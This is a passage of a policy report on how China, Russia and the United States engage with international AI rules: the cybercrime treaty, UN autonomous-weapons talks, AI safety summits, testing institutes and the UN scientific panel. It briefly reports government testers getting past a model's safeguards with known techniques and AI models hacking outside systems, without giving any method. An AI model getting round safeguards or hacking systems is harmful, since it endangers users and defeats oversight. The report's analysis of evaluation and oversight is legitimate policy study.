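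### An AI treaty on the same pattern

The cybercrime treaty already covers some evidence about AI. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write ransomware, the company's record of the conversation is stored data, and police abroad could ask for it. A treaty specifically on AI could add new crimes, such as releasing a highly capable model without testing it for dangerous abilities. Each government would then have to pass and enforce a law against those crimes and help others collect evidence against offenders. It would also have to name a contact available at any hour and preserve a company's records before anyone deletes them. These would be useful gains, and none would require a government to let foreign officials in.

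Such a treaty would do much less to reveal incidents unknown outside the country. A request has to summarise the relevant facts, so the requesting government must already know that something went wrong. Under the cybercrime treaty, states "may" pass on information without being asked, but they don't have to. A government that learned a model had helped someone attempt a biological attack could keep quiet without breaking any rule.

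Police access to data across borders would also be a poor way to check on a government's own AI programme. The request would go to the government under suspicion, which could refuse on security grounds, and the cybercrime treaty gives states full discretion over whether to release their non-public government records. The treaty does let states ask for help with "examining objects and sites", but local officials would normally do the examining, whereas on-site inspection brings in outsiders.

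China and Russia are already proposing to extend the treaty to AI, but their proposals target people who misuse AI, not governments or developers that fail to test it. When the General Assembly adopted the treaty, it also called for talks on a protocol that could add more crimes, and a UN meeting in January 2027 will take up the question. According to Anjum and Abdalla, China wants to criminalise the deliberate spread of false information using AI, and Russia's longer list includes the criminal use of AI alongside extremism. The EU wants evidence of a gap before anyone adds new crimes, and the United Kingdom, Norway and New Zealand are similarly cautious. They have a good argument, because the treaty is neutral about technology and so already covers fraud committed with AI. A protocol also could not pass soon, because the conference cannot consider one until the treaty has at least 60 members.

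### Where the three powers stand

The United States accepted cross-border access by consent when it ratified the Budapest Convention in 2006, and it runs a 24/7 contact point under that treaty. It has so far refused to join the UN cybercrime convention, though it did not block its adoption. Russia rejected Article 32(b) of the Budapest Convention, which allows access by consent. China never joined the Budapest Convention, but it did not help draft it and would have needed an invitation to join.

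China and Russia have signed the UN treaty but not ratified it, so they have not yet accepted its duties to preserve and share evidence. Those duties are specific enough to matter if the two countries carry them out. They have reduced incident reporting to a provision that only permits states to volunteer information. The treaty also has no working verification for now, because its conference has yet to decide how to review members. Russia planned to send the treaty to its parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations it had not yet specified. If those include an opt-out from the International Court of Justice, no court will be able to rule on Russia's refusals under the treaty.

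## The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats negotiating on hacking and cybercrime came to AI late, as one threat among several. A separate group in Geneva has discussed AI since 2014 because the group's subject is weapons that choose their own targets. For example, a drone might circle over a battlefield until its software recognises a tank, then strike without anyone approving the attack.

### The convention and its consensus rule

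The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons its 128 parties consider excessively cruel or indiscriminate. Its rules are in separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and other arms, and states choose which ones to join. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts. It has the same name and consensus rule as the cyber groups, but any party to the convention may attend.

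In 2023 the parties asked the group to produce "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" in time for their November 2026 Review Conference. The instrument could be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments that opposed a treaty could take part without conceding anything.

### Eleven principles and a rolling text

The group's first substantial product was a list of 11 guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in 2019. Under these principles, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for using them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful and should consider the risk that terrorists will acquire it. These points mostly restated existing obligations. The principles call for a responsible chain of human command, but they do not require human control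 over each attack or give outsiders any role in checking what states do.

From 2024 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on. The version in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) would have prohibited the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) whose effects commanders cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over other systems. It said states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and be able to switch the weapon off in time. States also had to have mechanisms for investigating and reporting possible violations of the law of war, but these were internal, so an army would report to its own government.

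In September 2025, 42 countries declared the text a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The parties' annual meeting that November used a shortened format and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. By August 2026 the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 countries ready to negotiate on the text, 66 of them parties to the convention. That is a narrow majority of the parties, but the consensus rule means a majority is not enough to adopt a decision.

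### What the group agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after several cuts. The chair had explained some of them the day before, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had dropped a paragraph that, in the December draft, told states to refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring unlawful systems. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He had also reduced another paragraph, apparently the one on incidents, to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters".

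A July draft had required these weapons to operate in a predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable way, but negotiators also dropped or weakened these requirements before adopting the final text without a vote. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, had called such requirements essential in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Brazil, Mexico and Cuba regretted the change. Traceability matters most for oversight because it lets investigators reconstruct why a weapon attacked a particular target.

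The remaining text contained a definition, a statement that the law of war applies, a requirement of control and human judgement, and measures on testing, legal review and responsibility. The definition covers any combination of weapons and components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and no intervention by its operator. The chair recorded that a system's capability determines whether it is covered, whatever its designers intended. So a drone that can find and attack any tank in an area without its operator's intervention is covered even if its maker sells it as a surveillance aircraft.

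The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quoted the Dutch foreign minister as saying that 128 countries had agreed. The convention has 128 members in total, and consensus requires only that no member present objects, so the figure does not show that all 128 actively supported the text.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Russia held up the opening of the conference on 16 November with a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties ended the week without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The parties instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international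 instrument, and will decide only after that whether it should be binding.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward", and the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. The group can now draft a complete text. But in September the American delegation had asked for a multi-year mandate with more time for legal and technical questions, and India had asked for time to continue deliberating. The outcome is much closer to those requests than to what Austria or Brazil wanted.

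### The votes in New York

Governments that wanted faster progress also went to the UN General Assembly, where resolutions need only a majority. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A second passed in December 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, and led to consultations in New York the following May. The third, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions.

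Russia voted against all three General Assembly resolutions. The United States supported the first two under President Biden and opposed the third under President Trump. India voted against the first, and China abstained on the first and third. The resolutions are not binding, but the Assembly could start treaty negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the cybercrime convention at Russia's request. Russia seems to prefer consensus only when it lacks the votes, since it maintains that discussing autonomous weapons outside the current consensus-based forum would be counterproductive.

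### Objections to a ban, to a treaty and to outside checks

A government can object to new prohibitions, to making them legally binding, or to letting others check its compliance, and it may raise one of these objections without the others. For example, China, Russia, India and the United States have all joined the convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which is a binding ban but has no inspectors.

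| Government | New prohibitions | A binding treaty | Checks by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Sees no convincing argument for any | Opposes it | Wants each state to decide how it exercises human control |
| United States | Prefers to clarify how existing law applies | Prefers voluntary norms | Offers voluntary exchanges about national practice |
| China | Has supported banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, narrowly defined | Open to one in principle | Has not pressed for any |
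| India | Warns against stigmatising new technology | Considers it premature | Would exchange best practices |
| Austria, Brazil, Mexico and others | Want prohibitions and regulations | Want negotiations now | Focus on the rules more than on inspection |

The ban China wants is less strict than it sounds. In 2018 China described the weapons it wanted to ban as ones that, among other things, could not be stopped after launch and could learn beyond human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would do little to restrict China.

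The treaty's supporters have concentrated on its prohibitions. In August 2026 the ICRC asked to add two clauses, which would have banned autonomous weapons that target people and restricted the others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. After the Review Conference, it returned to the first clause in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026). Either clause would add much to the law, but neither provides a way to check whether an army is obeying it.

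### Each state reviews its own weapons

All sides accept one safeguard, a legal review by the state that wants the weapon. China and Russia must conduct this review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, which is not a party to the protocol, reviews its weapons under its own military rules. A published Pentagon directive also requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

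No government has to publish its findings. The December 2025 draft encouraged a "voluntary exchange" of practices between states, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Just before the report's adoption, Turkey, which has not joined the protocol, said for the record that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations and that nothing in the text required "the sharing of proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to a UN transcript.

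National reviews have merit because a government's own lawyers can see classified test results that it would never show a foreign inspector, and they can demand changes before the weapon hurts anyone. But these lawyers work for the government that wants the weapon, and outsiders cannot tell whether it listened to them.

Software makes this harder because it changes after the review. An update to a drone's recognition software could alter which objects it identifies as tanks. The December draft asked states to review modifications that significantly affect targeting. France listed this subject among those missing from the adopted report, and the United States said the group had needed more time on it. Frontier AI has the same problem, since a developer can test a model before release and alter it afterward.

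Another difficulty is that the definition could cover a loose network in which one sensor spots a target, another confirms it and a third machine fires, as Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The machines taking part may change during a battle, so lawyers reviewing them one at a time beforehand might never examine the combination that carries out an attack.

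### Why everyone could support human control

Hardly any government wants to defend weapons outside human control. Russia calls human control an important element of compliance with the law of war, and in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed the need for it in decisions to use nuclear weapons. This agreement lasts only as long as governments do not have to define human control.

An officer might send fifty drones to destroy any military vehicle they find in a certain valley over the next six hours. Some governments would say she has sufficient control because she chose the target type, the place and the time. Others would want a person to approve each strike, or at least to watch and be able to stop it. Varella (2025) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that delegates were still debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" a year before the deadline.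 Russia proposed that "specific forms and methods of such control should be left up to states", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey insisted that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control.

This vagueness has a military reason. Enemy jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, and the drone would then be useless if a person had to approve every strike. Governments also worry about defending ships against missiles that arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. A sensible definition would have to allow for such cases, which is partly why the drafters preferred "context-appropriate" to a fixed rule.

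Compliance with even an exact definition would be hard to verify. Two identical drones could differ only in a software setting that decides whether they wait for approval, and an army could change that setting after an inspection. Mission logs would be better evidence because they show what the operator saw and did. But logs also reveal tactics and sensor performance, and the army could edit them. No army at war is likely to hand them over. If the group had kept the traceability requirement, armies would at least have had to build weapons that recorded enough for someone to check.

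### A common vocabulary, and the power to block

The American delegation said that a definition had "long eluded" the group, and it was right to count having one as progress. Governments can now compare their policies without first arguing over what they are comparing, and future negotiators have a starting point. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the report as an inadequate record of the talks but a sufficient foundation for treaty negotiations. AI safety negotiators have no agreed definition of a serious incident, and one would help them even before anyone had a duty to report such incidents.

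Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, after three years of drafting. Under the consensus rule, the others had to accept the changes or lose the report. Panama suggested using Article 8 of the convention, under which a conference to consider a new protocol is called if a majority of parties agree. This would stop a minority from blocking the conference, but any protocol would still need to be adopted by consensus, as the convention was.

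Singapore replied that a treaty without the states that make and use these weapons would hardly be effective. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a useful comparison, because its supporters negotiated it outside the convention after failing to get a ban by consensus. China, Russia, India and the United States never joined. The treaty has probably still reduced the use and sale of mines, but five of Russia's neighbours have left it since late 2025, mainly because Russia was never bound by it. An autonomous weapons treaty without the major powers would face the same problem, probably sooner, because drones are more useful to a modern army than mines.

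### What China, Russia and the United States agreed to

The United States, China and Russia all joined the consensus of September 2026. The United States has accepted national legal review and publishes its review policy, but seldom the results. China and Russia must conduct the same review under a protocol they joined, but they publish too little for outsiders to tell whether they do.

Russia, the United States and China have left the principle of human control with no practical effect, because each decides for itself what control means. Incident reporting has the same weakness, because reports stay within the state responsible for the incident. Russia and the United States refused to start negotiating a binding treaty in 2026. China did not refuse publicly, but it did little to help the treaty's supporters. The talks never reached the point where any of the three had to reject a proposal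 for outside inspection.

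## Testing frontier models: the AI summits and the network of institutes

Governments that would never let foreigners examine their drones have been more willing to discuss testing commercial AI models. They have held four AI summits since 2023, and nine countries and the EU run a network of public institutes that compare testing methods. Evaluation should be the easiest of the three kinds of commitment for states to accept, because they can do it at home. Even so, China, Russia and the United States have endorsed quite different sets of summit texts.

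| Text | China | Russia | United States | What it asks on testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Absent | Signed | National policies that include safety testing |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing, November 2023 | Did not join | Absent | Joined | Governments plan to test models and share some results |
| Seoul Declaration and statement of intent, May 2024 | Did not join | Absent | Joined | Governments intend to make their methods more compatible |
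| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Did not sign | Absent | Signed | Work on thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Signed | Did not sign | Declined | Nothing new |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Nothing binding |

### Bletchley Park, 2023

The United Kingdom invited China to the first summit despite complaints from some British politicians. Computer Weekly lists both China and the United States among the signatories, who agreed that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm and pledged to develop policies that included tools for safety testing. They added that national approaches might differ with circumstances and law.

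On the second day a smaller group, which did not include China, met to discuss government testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of that session, lists the participants as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, along with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

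The group left each government in charge of models developed in its own country. Governments recognised a growing role in seeing that outside evaluators test those models before and after release, under local law. Their boldest promise was a plan to share the results with other countries where a model would be deployed. If an American company were about to sell a model in Italy, for example, the US government would tell the Italian government what its testers had found. But the promise applied only where sharing could be done "safely, securely and appropriately", and in this case the US government would decide whether that condition was met.

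The United Kingdom launched its AI Safety Institute at the same session and wanted it ready to test the models due in 2024. The institute depended on the companies' voluntary cooperation. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had still not let it test their models before release.

### Seoul, 2024

The ten countries and the EU met again in Seoul on 21 May 2024 and signed a declaration with an annex on testing, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Its wording is cautious. The signatories "intend" to coordinate, will be "endeavouring" to make their methods compatible, and list steps that "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, so a government could do nothing without breaking its word. They also stated a shared ambition to build an international network of institutes,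 and they built it within six months, so a text without duties can still get officials to act.

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a wider statement, which Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described as a plan to set red lines on AI risk. They wanted to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, and to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. China attended but did not sign. The Paris summit produced no such thresholds.

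#### The companies' promises

Companies promised more than governments did. A UK government press release announced that 16 companies, including Zhipu.ai of China, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. MLex (2025) reported that more Chinese companies, including MiniMax, had joined by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would assess its models and which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the intolerable level.

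No government has accepted a rule that strict in a summit text, but each company sets its own threshold and decides whether it has crossed it. The commitments also keep outside evaluation within national borders. A company should consider, as appropriate, tests by independent evaluators and by its "home government", the government of the country where it is headquartered. For OpenAI that would be the US government, and for Zhipu the Chinese government. Zhipu's signature in May 2024 on a document negotiated by Britain and South Korea had seemed to connect the two systems, but in January 2025 the United States put the company on its export blacklist.

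*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks published by companies and concluded that their discretionary wording limits what a regulator can verify. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. The study considers the frameworks more useful for improving a company's own risk management than for holding it to account. Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax had published a framework by the deadline, the opening of the Paris summit.

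Even a well-known framework can leave the final decision to management. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard by an American non-profit, praised OpenAI's external testing but urged the company to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group and to make its thresholds measurable and enforceable from outside the company.

### Paris, 2025

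The AI Action Summit, which France hosted and India co-chaired in February 2025, shifted the focus mostly to investment, access and sustainability. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed a closing statement that only noted the voluntary commitments made in Seoul.

The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign, for different reasons. The British wanted more in the text about the dangers, and a spokesperson said that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The Americans wanted less regulation of any kind, and their vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the summit that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

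The statement did not call for checks on models, so neither government was refusing such checks, and China gave up nothing by signing.

### New Delhi, 2026

On 21 February 2026, the day after Kratsios rejected global governance of AI at the Indian summit, the United States endorsed the summit's declaration. ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists the United States, China and Russia among the signatories, and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) also reports the American and Chinese endorsements. According to the state broadcaster, India's official count of 88 included international organisations as well as countries, so ThePrint's "88 nations" slightly overstates the number of countries. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), an Indian government information page, later put the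 total at 91.

The declaration was easy for everyone to join because it is not binding, stresses respect for national sovereignty, and covers seven broad themes, such as wider access to AI resources, economic growth and secure, trusted systems. On testing, it was one of the "purely symbolic" gestures that Kratsios had warned against.

The summit texts thus became less substantive as more countries joined. The only texts that described government testing in any detail came from eleven like-minded parties, and the only one that all three powers endorsed does not require testing.

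### The network of institutes

The Seoul signatories launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members have not changed since then: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), lists research and testing among four priorities and says members will share the most relevant results "as appropriate".

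Kenya became a member without having signed the Seoul statement of intent, which shows that the founders could admit a country from outside their original group when they wanted to. China had no designated institute in November 2024, which gave the founders a practical reason to leave it out, but it has had one since early 2025 and is still not a member.

#### Joint tests

In the network's first exercise, a 2024 pilot, several institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on several languages, and on whether it made things up when answering from a supplied text. They found that small differences in method could change the model's scores.

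Singapore led a second exercise, which tested two models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi and Swahili. Human reviewers still had to check the automated scoring. The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. That finding is useful to governments whose citizens don't use English, and they could not easily get it from a test designed in California. A third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the work on hacking. Safe behaviour in conversation did not reliably predict how a model behaved once it had tools.

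The first two exercises used models whose developers had published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone could download them, so no government had to ask another for access and no company had to reveal anything new. The exercises taught the institutes how to test models but did not establish a right to test them.

Test results depend heavily on how many attempts the tester allows. If a model breaks into a practice computer system on one attempt in five, a tester who allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20%, while one who allows ten independent attempts will see at least one success 89% of the time. This is because the chance that all ten fail is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. A government that receives only the 20% figure cannot tell whether the model is weak or the tester stopped early.

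#### A new name

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said that the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and that Britain would coordinate the group.

Two of the institutes had already dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. The Commerce Department made it part of CAISI's job to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. With that mandate, CAISI could hardly join anything that looked like an international regulator. The network's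 more technical name probably made it easier for the United States to stay.

The narrower focus has had results. The British institute AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members completed their first joint guidance at their 2026 meeting in Seoul. It advises outside evaluators on how to define what they are measuring, set up and score tests so that others can compare them, and keep adequate logs. It also covers elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full capabilities. This addresses the problem in the calculation above, though no institute has to follow the advice.

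### China's counterparts

China launched its equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, around the time of the Paris summit. The association is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry, and it gives foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart to talk to. Unlike the British institute, it does not have a large technical staff of its own.

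Some of its members do serious work on dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, and tested a range of models against it for help with biological weapons, hacking, persuasion and other dangers. The framework used green, yellow and red zones, and most of the approach would be familiar to evaluators in London. The laboratory reported that no model had reached red, but could not rule out that several had reached yellow on biology.

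In December 2024 an industry alliance announced that 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, had promised to set up safety teams, test their models with simulated attacks and be more open about risks. These promises leave out the most important Seoul commitment, which is to define a level of risk at which a company would stop development, but they cover big companies that never signed in Seoul.

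### What governments demand at home

#### China

China has the strictest compulsory pre-release testing of the three powers. Since August 2023, a company offering generative AI to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator if the service could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most chatbots. To prepare under a 2024 technical standard, companies must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and test the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Officials also run their own tests, and companies cannot launch a model that fails.

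But this mainly tests what a chatbot says. The standard groups its 31 risks under headings such as socialist values, discrimination and commercial violations, and no heading is about helping someone make a pathogen. The rules also exempt models that a company only uses internally. Separate government guidance discusses weapons and loss of control but does not require a test for either.

#### The European Union

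The EU's AI Act covers the dangers that China's compulsory tests mostly leave out. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then evaluate the model, partly by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply and generally calls for independent outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

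The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself and request access to it, including its source code. From August 2026 the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and in serious cases require the developer to withdraw a model from the EU market.

So the European Commission can judge an American or Chinese model, and its judgement can have consequences. This is less intrusive than it sounds, because a developer accepts European law by selling in Europe, as a foreign carmaker does. The Commission cannot stop the developer from releasing the same model in Texas or Shenzhen, and it cannot easily examine a model built elsewhere and not put on the European market.

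#### The White House accord

The American executive order of June 2026 encourages but does not require companies to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The testing framework is confidential. In September, the American advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) sent President Trump a coalition letter asking for its publication. If American campaigners cannot read the framework, foreign governments presumably know little about it either.

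On 29 September 2026, after AI models had hacked outside systems, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers of control. Each company must monitor its models, give an internal team the power to check that the monitoring works, bring in an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and send the reports to an independent committee of its board.

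In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

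Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Trump also told reporters that the models' complexity made it "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", but outside evaluators have already tested such models for several years. The auditors' independence is a harder problem than their competence. They will report to the board of the company that hired them, and they will begin without a common standard. Clients also pay financial auditors, but those auditors apply published standards and sign an opinion that investors can read.

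Basu (2026) described the accord in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as formalising industry self-regulation, though he noted that it mentions possible future laws. The accord still goes further than the June order in one respect, because it asks companies to let in auditors from outside government. The clause on auditors does not require them to be American, so a company could hire a British firm without involving diplomats.

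### The G7 questionnaire

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, instead agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation in Paris, opened a system for reporting on it. A company fills in a questionnaire about how it identifies risks, tests and secures its models, and governs itself, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, took part in the first round.

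The companies describe their own practices in their answers. The OECD does not visit them or check what they write, and a company that leaves something out faces no penalty. Still, the answers present different companies' practices side by side under the same headings, and a false answer would embarrass a company if a whistleblower or a court later exposed it. The arrangement also has an advantage for governments, since they don't have to do anything under it.

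### What crosses borders and what does not

Testing methods are the easiest thing for governments to share, because a government that adopts another's way of scoring a test reveals no secrets and can drop the method at any time. The United States and China plan to exchange testing methods for much the same reason. Published standards and joint exercises on downloadable models have the same advantages.

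Tests for the most dangerous capabilities are the hardest to share between countries. In work for the network, the Canadian institute argued for being open about an evaluation's purpose and method but withholding material such as questions about biological or nuclear weapons and new ways around safeguards. That caution is sensible, but two countries may then use the same procedure for biological tests with quite different questions, and neither can tell whose are harder.

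Cross-border access to unreleased models has been fairly regular only between the United States and the United Kingdom. In late 2024 their institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. American testers found that publicly known techniques got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic released the model and had no duty to wait for a better result. The British testers had access because the companies agreed to it and because the two governments trust each other with far more sensitive intelligence.

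Few other pairs of countries could copy that arrangement. An unreleased model is worth stealing, and the tester may learn about weaknesses or hacking skills before the model's other users do. Governments also care about who gets access first. The 30-day American window gives American officials and infrastructure operators time to prepare for what a model can do, while a power company in Poland would presumably have to wait for the release.

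Even when a company grants access on its own terms, outside testers can have little say in the findings. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement, apparently Google DeepMind's, in which outside testers choose their own methods. The company's own experts then review the model's outputs, rate how harmful they are and write the reports.

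None of the three powers would accept a foreign verdict that could stop a release. The United States has not claimed a general power to block unsafe models at home, so it is unlikely to give one to foreigners. China has such a power over public chatbots, but it applies political criteria that no other government would accept as a test of safety. It is also reasonable to fear abuse, because a rival could delay a competitor's product by months by failing its model, and a bad test score is open to dispute.

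CAISI provided a mild example in September 2025, when it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. It did not need China's permission because the weights were public. It reported that the models were less capable than American ones and much easier to hijack, and the American commerce secretary used the findings to warn against relying on foreign AI. The measurements may well have been right, but they came from an institute whose mandate includes promoting American industry, so a Chinese official could reasonably ask for a neutral tester before giving any foreign evaluation legal force.

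### Where the three powers stand on evaluation

The United States' promises on joint testing do not require it to do anything, because they use terms such as "plan", "intend" and "as appropriate". It has still done much of what they describe, through joint exercises, guidance and tests with the British, but it could stop at any time without breaking them. It refused to sign the Paris statement, which contained no duty to test. At home it has chosen voluntary testing and company-paid auditors.

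China has also stripped its evaluation commitments of substance, and they have produced less abroad. It signed the statements at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi but not the texts that described government testing. This was not clearly a refusal, because there is no public sign that the other signatories asked it to join. China does run compulsory tests at home, but they mostly test for other things.

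Russia has endorsed only the New Delhi Declaration, which commits it to no action. None of the three has accepted a foreign evaluator's right to see an unreleased model or to stop its release, and no summit text contains such a request.

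## The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI

Host governments decided whom to invite to the AI summits, and the testing network has only ten members. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI that answer to all 193 of its member states. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies, academics and campaigners.

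An advisory body recommended both the panel and the Dialogue in September 2024, citing the existing scientific panels on climate change and atomic radiation. That month, governments promised to set them up in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, and the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the result as a "minimum common denominator".

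### The limits in resolution 79/325

The Assembly confined both bodies to civilian AI, and negotiators widened the exclusion of military AI during the talks. In the second revision of the draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the words "non-military domain" described only the earlier Compact. The third draft excluded military AI from the resolution. The fourth, dated 17 July, excluded it from everything the panel and the Dialogue do, and the Assembly adopted that wording. Civilian and military AI are hard to separate because a hospital and an army can use the same frontier model. The panel has since concluded that it may not assess malicious uses of chemical and biological technology where they concern the military. It can therefore study whether a chatbot would help a terrorist make a pathogen, but not whether it would help a state's weapons laboratory.

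The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), sets the other limits. The panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts may write that companies' safety tests miss dangerous behaviour, but not that governments should require better tests.

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, picks the members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Governments can nominate candidates, whom the Secretary-General must give "due consideration". This arrangement is a compromise, since many governments, according to CSIS, stressed the right of states to shape the panel, while many Western governments favoured an independent, expert-led process based on merit. The first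 group made the point in speeches when the Assembly adopted the resolution and when the Dialogue was launched.

The Assembly gave the panel no power to inspect laboratories, obtain documents or question companies. The panel's task is "synthesizing and analysing existing research", so it depends on what others choose to publish. Its funding comes partly from voluntary contributions. The Assembly can reconsider the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Compact during its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027.

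The Dialogue is weaker still. It meets for up to two days a year to discuss cooperation and share good practice. Its topics include safe AI and "robust human oversight", but not evaluation or incident reporting.

### The vote on the panel's members

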